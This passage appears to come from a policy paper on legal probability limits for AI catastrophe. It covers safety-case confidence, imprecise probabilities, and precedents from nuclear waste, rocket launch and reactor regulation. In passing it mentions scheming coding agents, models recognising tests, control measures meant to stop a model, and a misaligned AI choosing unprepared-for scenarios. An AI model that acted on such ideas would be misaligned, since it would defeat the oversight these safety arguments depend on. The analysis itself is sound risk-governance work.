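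These results assume that the demands represent real use and that someone would notice every failure. An operator could meet both conditions when testing a chatbot for wrong answers. But if a disposition appears only when an unusual opportunity arises, a hundred ordinary demands are not representative, and the bound stays close to *x*.

Which beliefs count as the worst case also depends on what is being calculated. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, shows that the beliefs that give the highest average failure rate are not the ones that give the least confidence that the rate is below a limit. Using the wrong set leads to unjustified optimism. A regulator therefore can't choose a cautious method of calculation until the law specifies whether the limit applies to the mean or to a percentile.

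### Confidence in AI safety cases

Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in part of an AI safety case, an argument that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. The part they studied was the claim that it would take no more than seven days to detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline. They used Assurance 2.0, which the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed for building and challenging such arguments.

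That modest claim depends on seven judgments all being right. One method of combining them adds up the doubts, and another multiplies the confidences as if the judgments were independent. With illustrative confidences of 60, 80 and 90 percent in three of the seven, and further doubts about the rest, multiplying gave 20 percent overall and adding the doubts gave zero. Reaching 95 percent overall would take about 99.3 percent confidence in each judgment. A limit of one in 10,000 would in the worst case require 99.99 percent overall, or about 99.9986 percent in each judgment, and a complete safety case has many more parts.

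Barrett, Fox and colleagues expected even 99.3 percent to be very hard to achieve for judgments about the future. Their method of estimating such figures uses language models to play the roles of a panel of experts. Other people can rerun the procedure and see its reasoning, which is an improvement on an undocumented guess, but the answer may still be wrong even if it is repeatable.

A good reply to this pessimism is that a flaw in a safety case seldom means certain catastrophe. A company might take nine days instead of seven to withdraw a model, and nothing irreversible might happen. So the confidence the law should require depends on how dangerous a failed argument would be. The figures in the table are based on the generous assumption that a sound argument leaves no risk.

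| Chance of catastrophe if the argument fails | Confidence needed for a limit of 1% | For one in 10,000 | For one in 100 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 99% | 99.99% | 99.999999% |
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | 99.99999% |
| 1% | any | 99% | 99.9999% |

The looser limit looks attainable on these figures. A company could meet it with 90 percent confidence in its safety case if it could also show that a failure of the case would lead to catastrophe no more than one time in ten. Russell's limit requires more confidence than anyone has shown how to justify for a complex argument, even if failure would usually be harmless. The looser limit is still difficult to meet because showing the one in ten requires a second argument, about what happens when the safety case fails, and that argument could also be wrong.

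Several different arguments for the same conclusion would help, as Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest and as Ord and colleagues suggested for particle colliders. If two independent arguments each have a 1 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in 10,000. A company might argue both that its model cannot cause a catastrophe and that its controls would stop the model if it tried. But if both arguments rely on tests that the model could recognize as tests, and this shared weakness accounts for a tenth of each argument's 1 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound rises to about one in 1,000.

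Other ways of expressing confidence avoid percentages. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes "Baconian probabilities", which count how many of the identified doubts the developer has resolved, such as 19 out of 20. An inspector could check that count, but nobody has defined how much each resolved doubt should raise confidence, and the unresolved one might be the one that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020) allows developers to make an absolute claim, such as that the system has no faults, and separately estimate the chance that it is true. The same assumption made Bishop and colleagues' bound much less pessimistic. It is better suited to a small program that engineers can verify mathematically than to a large neural network whose goals nobody can list.

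Some people think demands for firm probabilities hold AI to a standard that other fields don't meet. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers also had no large statistical trials before its fatal launch. On this view, AI differs from other fields only in degree. Risk managers often have to use experts' imprecise and contested probability judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. Like Molly Hickman's defence of forecasts, this argument supports using rough numbers to inform a decision more than making legality depend on them.

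In their 2026 work, Barrett and colleagues tested how far the method could go. They first applied it to a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, and could list many of the ways a scheming agent might cause harm. They then sketched the argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with current techniques would cause a catastrophe. They could divide the argument into claims, attach evidence to each and list objections. But they suspected that nobody could resolve all the serious objections, and that it would therefore probably be impossible to describe the remaining doubt and how much confidence it leaves. A company arguing that the same systems were safe would have to answer many of the same questions, and might be unable to give *x* any value.

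## Can the limit be applied when no single probability is justified?

An assessor who can't say how much doubt remains about a safety case can't justify a single probability of catastrophe. She may still be confident that the probability is between one in a million and one in 10, but have no grounds for choosing a figure within that range. If the legal limit is one in 10,000, her range includes it, so the law needs a rule for deciding whether the company complies.

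### Risk, uncertainty and weight

Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) uses "risk" for uncertainty that can be measured and "uncertainty" for the kind that can't. An insurer faces risk in this sense, because it knows roughly how many of 10,000 houses will burn down this year, though not which ones. Knight thought measurable uncertainty was "not in effect an uncertainty at all" (quoted in Econlib's *Risk versus Uncertainty, or Mr. Slate versus Great-Aunt Matilda*). Policy analysts often call the unmeasurable kind deep uncertainty.

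In the same year, John Maynard Keynes denied that every probability has a numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*. He also separated the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence behind it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but Keynes held that it always adds weight. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and a second coin, which may be biased, has never been tossed. Many people would put the chance of heads at one half for both, so a limit on probability alone would treat the coins alike, even though the figure for the tested coin has far more weight behind it.

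Bayesians who use single numbers reply that the weight of the evidence is reflected in how easily a belief changes. If the untested coin lands heads once, someone with a uniform prior raises the chance of heads on the next toss from 50 to 67 percent. For the tested coin, one more head raises it to only 50.5 percent. That is true, but it gives no reason to prefer betting on the tested coin, as many people do.

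### Ellsberg's urn

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) contains the best-known evidence for this preference. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Most people would rather win $100 if a red ball is drawn than if a black one is. But when yellow also wins in both bets, most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

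No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more probable than black. Adding yellow to both sides can't reverse this, so "red or yellow" must be more probable than "black or yellow". Both preferred bets have known chances, 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow".

Carelessness alone doesn't explain these choices. Leonard Savage, whose axioms rule them out, made such choices himself when Ellsberg tested him, and kept to them after seeing that they conflicted with his axioms. Ellsberg thought many people in this position act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate implies, though they don't expect it to happen.

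The interpretation is still disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that some experiments find the pattern less often than its fame suggests, and that the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein explain it as a habit of suspicion. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet with unknown odds may know something the other side doesn't. An AI regulator has good reason for the same suspicion, because the company chooses most of the evidence the regulator sees.

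### A range in place of a number

The philosopher Isaac Levi and the statistician Peter Walley developed theories in which a person's belief can be a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has a precise opinion that the evidence doesn't exclude and revises it by Bayes' rule. The lowest and highest probabilities that members give to an event are its lower and upper values. The range might run from 0 to 1 for the untested coin and would be very narrow for the tested one.

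A range can also arise when every measurement is precise. Suppose a catastrophe requires two safeguards to fail in the same month, and each fails in one month out of 1,000. If the assessor doesn't know how the failures are related, she can say only that

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ *P*(both fail) ≤ min(*p*, *q*),

where *p* and *q* are the safeguards' separate failure probabilities. The range therefore runs from zero, if they never fail together, to one in 1,000, if they always do. An assessor who reported one in a million would be assuming that the failures were independent. That may be reasonable, but nothing in the two failure rates supports it.

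### Three verdicts on the same range

The law could compare the limit with the highest probability in the assessor's range, the lowest or one in between. The table applies a limit of one in 10,000 to this range, which runs from one in a million to one in 10.

| Value tested | Figure | Verdict | What a party must show to win |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper | one in 10 | breach, by a factor of 1,000 | The company must rule out every probability above the limit |
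| Lower | one in a million | compliance, by a factor of 100 | The regulator must rule out every probability below the limit |
| Arithmetic midpoint | about 5% | breach, by a factor of 500 | The company must get the upper value below about one in 5,000 |
| Geometric midpoint | about one in 3,200 | breach, by a factor of 3 | The company must get the upper value below one in 100 |

The assessor's evidence is the same in every row. The choice of which value to test determines who loses when that evidence is inconclusive, so it assigns the burden of proof. Stuart Russell wants developers to prove that their systems are safe, so he should favor testing the upper value. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the burden on those who want to restrict AI, which supports testing the lower value. If the range runs from 0 to 1, testing the upper value forbids every system, and testing the lower value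 permits every system.

If the law tests an intermediate value, the result depends heavily on how that value is calculated. With a weighted average of the lower and upper values, the company breaches the limit as soon as the upper value gets a weight of more than about one in 1,000. The geometric midpoint is more lenient, but it fails badly when the lower value is zero, because the midpoint is then zero too and the company complies however high the upper value is.

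The burden also affects what companies try to learn. If the limit applies to the upper value, a company has a reason to collect evidence that rules out the worst possibilities. If it applies to the lower value, ignorance protects the company, because only good evidence of danger can push that value over the limit.

### Learning from 20 safe deployments

Walley also had a method for turning a record of events into a range. It uses the same Beta priors as the three assessors who disagreed about 20 safe deployments, but it doesn't choose among them. The assessor fixes only how much imaginary experience the prior contains, *s* = *a* + *b*, and lets the number of imaginary catastrophes *a* be anything from zero to *s*. After *n* safe deployments, the probability that the next one ends in catastrophe runs from

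0 to *s* / (*s* + *n*).

With *s* = 2, 20 safe deployments give a range of 0 to 9.1 percent, which includes all three assessors' estimates, from 0.05 to 4.5 percent. The upper value falls below one in 10,000 only after about 20,000 safe deployments. That is somewhat fewer than the 30,000 the frequentist inspector needed, but no more practical. Setting *s* to 1 would halve the number of deployments required, so the method reduces the arbitrary choices from two to one but does not eliminate them.

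The lower value stays at zero until a deployment ends in catastrophe. If the 21st deployment did, the range would become 4.3 to 13 percent, and a regulator who relied on this record and tested the lower value could find a breach only then. A test of the lower value would therefore not be refutable unless the regulator had evidence other than the record of deployments.

An assessor who admits complete ignorance by allowing every prior can never learn from evidence, though this approach may seem more honest. Some of those priors put the probability of catastrophe at 1 or arbitrarily close to it, others at 0 or arbitrarily close to it, and no finite record will bring them all together. The range therefore stays at 0 to 1, and evidence can't persuade a regulator who claims to know nothing at all about AI risk. Walley accepted this as the natural result of assuming nothing, and instead recommended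 priors that assume very little.

New evidence can even widen a range of probabilities, an effect philosophers call dilation. Suppose assessors agree that a certain type of model has a 0.8 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, just within the limit. A new test flags half of these models, but nobody knows whether the flagged ones are more dangerous or less. A flagged model's probability could then be anywhere from zero, if all the danger lies in the unflagged half, to 1.6 in 10,000, if it all lies in the flagged half. The same range applies to an unflagged model. If compliance depends on the upper value, a company that complied before the test is in breach afterwards, whatever the result.

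The philosopher Roger White considers dilation a sign of a problem with imprecise probabilities. Defenders of these probabilities answer that each committee member has updated correctly, and that the members always disagreed about what the test meant. I think the defenders are right about belief, but a company's lawyers would still advise against running the test. A regulator could avoid this by finding out what a test measures before counting its results.

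### Does a decision reveal a single number?

The main objection to this argument is that officials have to act, and their actions reveal a single probability even if they state a range. Savage's derivation of probabilities from preferences supports this for anyone who follows his axioms. The imaginary lottery placed a regulator's credence between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. If she were offered it again at chances in between, the chance at which she switched from accepting to refusing would be her probability.

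The argument assumes that she has a definite preference at every step. The philosopher Mark Kaplan distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being undecided, and adding a small benefit to one option can reveal the difference. Suppose she has no preference between the AI risk and a lottery at one in 3,000, and we add a million dollars for public hospitals to one side. If she were indifferent, the money would settle her choice. If she is undecided because she has no idea how large the AI risk is, the money probably won't settle it. She may still have to grant or refuse a permit that day, but making a forced choice doesn't show that she had a probability in mind.

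*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga, 2010) makes the most influential argument against ranges. Elga concedes that ranges look sensible at first. If a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag, it seems absurd to have a precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste. He then describes two bets on a claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who takes both bets is certain to gain $5.

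Someone with a single probability always wants at least one of the bets, because A is favorable below 60 percent and B is favorable above 40 percent. Someone whose range is 10 to 80 percent could find each bet optional when it is offered, refuse both, and miss out on the $5 they would have gained for certain by taking both. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do that if they knew in advance that both bets were coming.

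He also rejects the obvious repairs. The person could bet according to the midpoint of the range, 45 percent, but valuing a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true at exactly $45 is no less arbitrary than giving the claim a probability of exactly 45 percent. Or the person could resolve to accept B after refusing A. Elga objects that the possible gains and losses from B are the same whether or not anyone offered A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat the two cases differently.

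A regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose a company proposes two safety updates, and nobody knows which of two weaknesses attackers will use. Update A raises the monthly risk by 10 in a million if attackers choose the first weakness and lowers it by 15 in a million if they choose the second. Update B has the same effects with the weaknesses swapped. Together they lower the risk by 5 in a million either way. If the probability that attackers choose the first weakness is anywhere from 10 to 80 percent, A might raise the expected risk by up to 5 in a million and B by up to 7.5 in a million. A regulator who refuses every update that might increase the expected risk will refuse both.

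In reply to Elga, Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, and separately Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich, pointed out that one kind of rule for choosing with ranges does forbid refusing both bets. Elga accepted this in an erratum. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can choose rationally. They think a reasonable rule may permit refusing both bets, and that the rule that forbids this gives odd advice in other cases.

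In practice, a regulator can avoid the problem if the company submits both updates together or the law limits the risk from the company's whole operation. Regulators also routinely treat their own past decisions as binding, a solution Elga finds pointless for a lone gambler. Every regulator is less than ideal, and Elga adds in a note that his argument isn't a problem for theories about how less-than-ideal people should use imprecise probabilities.

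Even if Elga is right that rationality requires a sharp probability, that would not settle which probability a legislature should use. He points out that this requirement doesn't imply that the evidence allows only one. His argument therefore doesn't rule out that one assessor could rationally assign a probability of exactly one in a million and another exactly one in 10, in which case the law would still have to choose between them.

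### Acting without a single number

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule, called maxmin, that needs only the range of probabilities. A person finds each option's worst expected result across all admissible probabilities, then chooses the option whose worst result is best. This explains the choices from Ellsberg's urn. The rule favors red over black because a bet on red is worth $33 whatever the urn contains, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. It favors "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" because the first is worth $67, while the second could be worth only $33.

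Maxmin can be far too cautious. Suppose an AI system would save 100,000 lives through medical research but might cause a catastrophe that would kill two million. In expectation, the system saves lives if the probability of catastrophe is below one in 20. The assessor's range extends to one in 10, where the expected loss is 200,000 lives, so maxmin rejects the system. It would do so even if she had no reason to think the probability was near the top of the range, and a single study that raised the top of the range could reverse a decision.

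Maxmin doesn't always favor refusal. If refusing a permit would leave the lead to a rival whose system might have a 12 percent chance of causing the same catastrophe, maxmin supports granting the permit to the system at 10 percent. A legal limit that tests the upper value can't allow for this, because it compares the system with a fixed number and not with what would happen if the permit were refused.

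Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed a less pessimistic approach called robust decision making. Analysts use a computer model to test a proposed policy in thousands of possible futures, which differ in the assumptions that nobody can settle. They look for conditions shared by the futures in which the policy fails, change the policy to protect against them, and test it again. They can then work out how probable the remaining bad conditions would have to be for another policy to look better. In the medical example this threshold is one in 20, and officials may find it easier to judge whether a risk is above or below that figure than to estimate the risk itself.

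Robust decision making requires a model that predicts what would happen in each future. In a small exercise of this kind, Li Gan tested a monthly ceiling under ten assumptions about safety research. The ceiling did badly because it made a catastrophe more likely under at least one of them. The result also depends on which futures the analysts include, and a policy that performs tolerably in all of them may do much worse than another policy in the most likely ones. The method could help a legislature choose between a probability limit and some other rule, but an inspector can't use it to determine whether a company has broken the limit.

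### Deep uncertainty, or just a lot of it?

The assessor might be wrong to think she can't do better than a range. If her uncertainty is wide but ordinary, she can spread her belief over the range and use the mean. Spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude, from one in a million to one in 10, gives a mean of about 0.87 percent. Under a limit of one in 10,000, a company would fail on both the mean and the upper value. Under a limit of 1 percent, it would pass on the mean and fail on the upper value, so whether it complied would depend on which kind of uncertainty the assessor had.

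*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI risk is worse than Knight's uncertainty, because nobody can even list the events that need probabilities. The paper contrasts AI with drug regulation, where a regulator may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but doctors know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it. With AI, some of the worst possibilities may be ones that nobody has thought of. The even spread over orders of magnitude is also just a convention. If the top of the range were one in 5 instead of one in 10, the mean would be 1.6 percent, and the company would fail under the 1 percent limit too.

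On the other side, a statute can define a catastrophe by its result, such as the deaths of more than a billion people, and a person can judge how likely that is without listing every way it could happen. People also don't seem to be completely ignorant about the probability, since hardly anyone thinks an AI catastrophe next month is as likely as heads on a coin toss. The endpoints of a range need justifying too. An assessor who can't defend 0.3 percent as her probability will struggle to defend exactly 10 percent as her upper value, and a company close to the limit would challenge that value.

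I find the argument about endpoints the strongest of these, but it shows that ranges are rough, not that a single number would be better. The answer probably differs between harms. Criminals already misuse AI models, and an estimate of how often they will do so next year has ordinary uncertainty. A takeover by a system more capable than any that exists is much closer to the kind of uncertainty Knight described.

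### Writing the scenarios down

Carpenter and colleagues also propose a way to reduce the uncertainty that comes from failing to imagine what could go wrong. They base it on an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism insurance. The Treasury asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday, with the wind from the southwest. No such attack has happened, but the detail lets insurers work out which policies would have to pay.

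For AI, an agency would write similar stories. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars, which then carry 5,000 people. Experienced underwriters, working separately from the writers, would estimate how often such an event would happen, *λ*, and the average loss when it did, *ξ*. The agency would add *λ* × *ξ* to its estimate of total expected losses, publish the story and the figures, and then write another story.

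Carpenter and colleagues compare this with an analyst who never speculates systematically and notices a given risk with probability *π*. On average, that analyst underestimates the expected loss by (1 − *π*) × *λ* × *ξ*. If the subway attack happens once in 200 years and kills 1,000 people, the expected loss is five deaths a year, and an analyst with a one-in-five chance of thinking of it underestimates that loss by an average of four deaths a year.

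The separation between writers and underwriters is meant to keep a scenario from getting a high probability just because it is vivid. Underwriters can read a frightening scenario and still assign it a frequency close to zero. But if the event has never happened, nobody can check their figure. The paper assumes that their errors about losses are random and average out to zero, so the estimates are less precise but not biased. Underwriters who all trained on familiar losses, such as hurricanes and burglaries, might well make the same mistake, and averaging their estimates would not remove it.

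So the process reduces uncertainty about what could happen but leaves most of the uncertainty about how likely it is. The model also gives no probability to events that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues warn that if a misaligned AI system knew which scenarios people had prepared for, it might choose one they hadn't, so they suggest keeping some of the scenarios secret.

Under a probability limit, writing scenarios would help a regulator more than a company. If the underwriters could defend a lower bound of one in 5,000 for a single scenario, the company would exceed a limit of one in 10,000, even if the law tested only the lower bound. A hundred scenarios with negligible probabilities would not show that the company complied, because the upper bound also has to cover scenarios the writers missed. The company would gain most from a scenario that revealed a weakness it could fix,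 such as a model that answers questions about nerve agents.

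## What do laws that already limit rare-disaster probabilities actually check?

American regulators have already had to decide which hypothetical scenarios a probability limit should cover. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, in a salt bed about 650 metres under the New Mexico desert, holds plutonium-contaminated waste from the nuclear weapons programme. Federal rules limit the chance that radioactive material will escape from it over 10,000 years. Nobody knows who will be drilling there thousands of years from now, so the regulator specified in the rule what future drilling to assume.

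Probability limits also apply to rocket launches and to missions to Jupiter's moon Europa. The US nuclear regulator has numerical goals for reactors but chose not to make them binding.

### Ten thousand years in a salt bed

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the limits for the waste plant, and the Department of Energy, which runs the plant, has to show that it meets them. Each radioactive substance has its own release allowance. Assessors divide each release by its allowance and add up the fractions, so a site that released half its allowance of plutonium and three tenths of its allowance of americium would score 0.8. Under the EPA's *Containment requirements* (2006), the chance of a score above 1 must be below one in 10, and the chance of a score above 10 must be below one in 1,000.

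The department calculates these chances by simulation. It gives each uncertain property of the site, such as how easily fluid moves through the rock, a probability distribution. A computer draws one value for each property and then simulates many possible futures, in which people drill into the site at different times and places. This produces a curve that gives the probability of exceeding each size of release if the drawn values are right. Repeating the process with new draws produces a family of curves. The probabilities within each curve come from chance events such as drilling, while the differences between curves come from ignorance about the site. Kaplan and Garrick also recommended separating chance from ignorance in this way.

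The rule also requires the department to show with 95 percent statistical confidence that the mean of the curves meets the limits, according to the EPA's *Results of performance assessments* (2006). FindLaw's *Results of performance assessments* has the same wording in a text dated January 2025. The department must also generate enough curves to be 95 percent sure that the highest of them exceeds 99 percent of all the curves the method could produce. That takes 299 independent draws, by the same arithmetic that gave 299 company-months for the AI Futures Project's limit. The department ran 300 draws on a simulated repository, which, unlike an AI company, can fail without hurting anyone.

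The 95 percent covers only the error from drawing a limited number of samples. More simulations would reduce that error but would not reveal whether the model had left out a route by which brine could carry plutonium to the surface.

The EPA requires a "reasonable expectation" of compliance, because proof over such a period "is not to be had in the ordinary sense of the word". Its non-binding *Guidance for Implementation of Subpart B* adds that officials may need to supplement the numbers with qualitative judgement. The department therefore meets the legal requirement if its evidence persuades the EPA, and the calculated probability is the main part of that evidence.

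Human behaviour is much harder to predict than rock. The site lies in the Delaware Basin, which has oil and gas, and people who had forgotten about the waste might drill into it. The EPA's *Consideration of drilling events in performance assessments* (2006) requires assessors to count the deep boreholes drilled in the basin over the previous 100 years and to assume that the same rate continues for the next 10,000, with the drilling technology in use when the department applies. The EPA's *Scope of performance assessments* sets the chance of mining at one in 100 each century, or 63 percent over the 10,000 years.

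EPA (1998) describes the resulting drilling scenarios. In one, a borehole goes through the waste and reaches a brine reservoir. In another, it meets only the waste. A third combines several boreholes of both kinds. Assessors don't have to consider anything worse than accidental drilling. The guidance explains that people can imagine intrusions no reasonable design could prevent, and that it is more productive to study those a better site or design could make less harmful.

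Assuming that future drilling will resemble past drilling makes the limit definite and checkable, because two assessors have to use the same drilling rate whatever they privately believe. But nobody seriously expects drillers in the year 9000 to use today's equipment, so the calculated probability is no longer anyone's credence about what will happen. And because assessors take the drilling rate from the 100 years before each application, an oil boom in the basin raises the assumed rate for the next 10,000 years.

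The waste rule lets assessors leave out any event with less than one chance in 10,000 of happening in 10,000 years, according to the regulation's text on FindLaw. That averages one in 100 million a year, which is also the risk of human extinction above which Stuart Russell's proposed limit would forbid an AI system.

The EPA required the department to repeat the calculation with some different models and input values. The calculated releases stayed within the limits, and the EPA certified the site in May 1998. The first waste arrived in 1999, and the department has to apply for recertification every five years. At each review, new measurements or a higher drilling rate could push the mean curve over a limit long before any waste escaped. The claim that the site meets the limits can therefore be refuted, provided the model includes the danger.

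In February 2014, a drum of waste burst underground because its packers at Los Alamos had mixed in an organic absorbent that reacted with the contents. A small amount of radioactive material reached the surface, and the site stopped accepting waste for about three years. The accident did not breach the containment limits, and the 10,000-year calculation did not cover it, because both apply only after workers have sealed the shafts.

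### One in 10,000 per launch

American launch licensing is the closest existing match to a limit on each AI deployment. The FAA's *Safety criteria*, current to August 2026, limit the expected number of deaths and serious injuries among the general public to 0.0001 per launch. The chance that a launch harms any particular member of the public and the chance that dangerous debris hits an aircraft must each be no more than one in a million. All licensing has taken place under this rule since March 2026 (FAA, 2026).

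An expected number of casualties is different from a probability. A launch with a one in 10,000 chance of injuring one person has the same expected number of casualties as a launch with a one in a million chance of injuring 100. The FAA therefore has a separate requirement for accidents with severe consequences, which operators can meet by installing a system that ends the flight if the rocket goes off course.

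In the simplest case, the expected number of casualties is

*E* = *p* × *a* × *d*,

where *p* is the probability that the rocket fails and drops debris on an area, *a* is the size of the zone in which the debris would hurt someone, and *d* is the number of people per unit of area. Suppose that *p* is 10 percent, *a* is 1,000 square metres and one person lives in each square kilometre. The result is one in 10,000, exactly at the limit. Over a city with 5,000 people per square kilometre, the same rocket would exceed the limit by a factor of 5,000. A real analysis adds up such products for every kind of failure, phase of flight and group of people.

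A rocket that often explodes can therefore fly legally if its debris falls in empty ocean. This makes the limit much easier to meet than a limit on failure. An AI developer has no equally dependable way to keep failures away from people, because an AI system is useful mainly where it can affect them.

The failure probability is still the input that most resembles the risk from a new AI model, and to estimate it the FAA has had to choose a reference class. For a vehicle with fewer than two flights, the operator must use the record of vehicles developed and launched "in similar circumstances". The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) reports that, in the first two launches of new rockets between 1980 and 2002, developers with no earlier success failed in 8 of 11 attempts and experienced developers failed in 5 of 18. The guide's method sets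 the failure probability at the upper end of a 60 percent confidence interval for the chosen class, which is about 86 percent for a newcomer and 40 percent for an experienced developer.

After two flights, the estimate is based on the vehicle's own record. The FAA will then accept a Bayesian estimate with a prior equivalent to one failure in two imaginary flights. This is the uniform prior, one of the three that gave very different answers after 20 AI deployments without a catastrophe, but here the choice hardly matters. If a rocket has failed twice in eight flights, the Bayesian estimate for the ninth is 30 percent and the figure in the guide's own table is 28 percent. After eight successes, the estimates are 10 and 9 percent. The figures are close because a few flights are enough to estimate a probability this large.

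The FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis*, draft guidance from August 2025, gives more detail on what makes vehicles similar. Operators can compare their designs, testing, safety organisations and experience, and give each earlier flight a weight from 0 to 1. They need a logical reason for each distinction, and the guidance gives separating every fourth flight from the rest as an example that has none. They should also check whether the record supports each distinction. That check works for rockets because many have failed, but it would not work for AI, which has no catastrophes on record.

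The FAA has good reason to prefer flight records to calculations from a rocket's parts. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data* (Cross and Vesely, 2018) reports that new rockets have failed on early flights significantly more often than such calculations predicted. The calculations usually describe a mature rocket, whose builders have already found most of the design and assembly errors. Experienced American developers lost 15 of the 151 first and second flights in the study, and an average rocket's chance of failing on its first flight can be ten times its mature rate. A safety argument for a new AI model could have the same weakness if it relied on separate tests of the model, the monitoring software and the staff, because some failures appear only when all the parts run together.

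SpaceX has breached the launch limit without hurting anyone, and the regulator found the breach. In December 2020, the company wanted to test SN8, a prototype of its Starship rocket, in Texas. *Putting the SpaceX-FAA dispute in context* (Eleazer) reports that SpaceX's own analysis showed the risk of casualties from a distant blast wave would exceed the limit. SpaceX asked for permission to exceed the maximum public risk. *SpaceX lacked FAA approval for launch that ended in fireball* (Levin and Bachman, 2021) reports that the FAA refused and SpaceX launched anyway.

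The rocket exploded on landing, with no reported injuries. SpaceNews reported that the FAA nevertheless found a violation and stopped any testing at the site that could affect public safety until it had approved the company's corrective actions. The agency expected to take no further enforcement action. According to an FAA letter quoted in The Independent's *SpaceX ignored safety warnings about its Starship rocket*, SpaceX staff had believed the risk was low enough. The launch was still illegal because the company had neither an accepted calculation below the limit nor a waiver.

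An accident does not prove a breach either. Three of Starship's five launches in 2025 ended in unexpected explosions, and two of them scattered debris over busy air routes. ProPublica found that at least 11 aircraft were in the closed airspace after the January explosion. Debris also damaged a car in the Turks and Caicos Islands. Kelvin Coleman, then head of the FAA's commercial space office, said the risk had stayed within the legal limits. He may be right, because the limits concern harm to people and aircraft rather than explosions. Outsiders could not check his claim because neither SpaceX nor the FAA released the debris data. One aerospace engineer told ProPublica that predictions of where such debris falls are at best "an educated guess". The FAA closed much more airspace for the May launch, partly because an updated analysis supported it.

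A limit on each launch also does not limit the total risk from all launches. The FAA authorised 204 commercial space operations in the 2025 fiscal year and forecasts 507 a year by 2036, according to Walsh, in *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing*. If every operation were exactly at its limit, there would be one expected casualty about every 49 years at 204 operations a year and every 20 years at 507. As one alternative, the FAA has suggested an annual risk budget for the whole industry. Members of the Aerospace Rulemaking Committee, a group of industry and government representatives, could not agree on any such approach but encouraged the FAA to consider raising the limits, according to the committee's *Recommendation Report* (2026).

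One way to meet the FAA's requirement on severe accidents is to limit the casualties expected *if* a particular failure happens, regardless of how unlikely that failure is. For spacecraft returning from orbit, the committee calls this calculation "virtually impossible", because debris could land across such a large area and the threshold is so low. These vehicles often can't end the flight early instead, so their operators routinely ask for waivers. The committee wants to replace the numerical limit with a requirement that the risk be "extremely remote". Companies had an interest in that recommendation, but the waivers suggest the difficulty is real.

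### Reactor goals that are not licence conditions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses American reactors and had the engineering data to make a probability limit look feasible. It proposed numerical safety goals in February 1982, tried them out for two years from March 1983 and adopted a final version in August 1986, according to an NRC history. Another NRC document gives the two health objectives. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Many industry commenters had asked for 1 percent.

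At the time, about five in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about two in 1,000 died of cancer. The objectives therefore amounted to annual risks of roughly five in 10 million for prompt death and two in a million for cancer death.

To check a plant against these figures, analysts have to estimate how often its core would be damaged, how often radioactive material would then escape, and how many people the release would kill. The last estimate depends on wind, evacuation and medical assumptions. The Commission therefore came to use benchmarks for the earlier steps: one in 10,000 a year for core damage, and one in 100,000 a year for a large release before people can evacuate. A plant at the second benchmark meets the goal for prompt deaths if such a release would have less than a 5 percent chance of killing an average neighbour.

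Designers of new American reactors calculate the core-damage figure, and the Commission compares the result with the benchmark. *Affirmative safety*, the paper that compares AI with reactors, describes the figure as something designers must show, but it is not a legal limit like the launch criteria. The policy statement was never a regulation, and the Commission uses its goals mainly to judge whether a new safety requirement would reduce risk enough to justify imposing it on existing plants.

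The 1986 statement attributed this restraint to large remaining uncertainties in the methods and gaps in the data, which is why the Commission called its numbers "aiming points". The Commission also left sabotage out of the goals because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. Its staff later suggested changes in the NRC's *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (1998) and in a revision of *Safety Goals for the Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* drafted by January 2001, but the Commission kept the 1986 text.

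A nuclear reactor's licence depends on rules that inspectors can apply to the plant itself. One rule requires the calculated temperature of the fuel's metal casing to stay below 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit if the reactor loses its coolant. Others cover backup power, testing and repairs.

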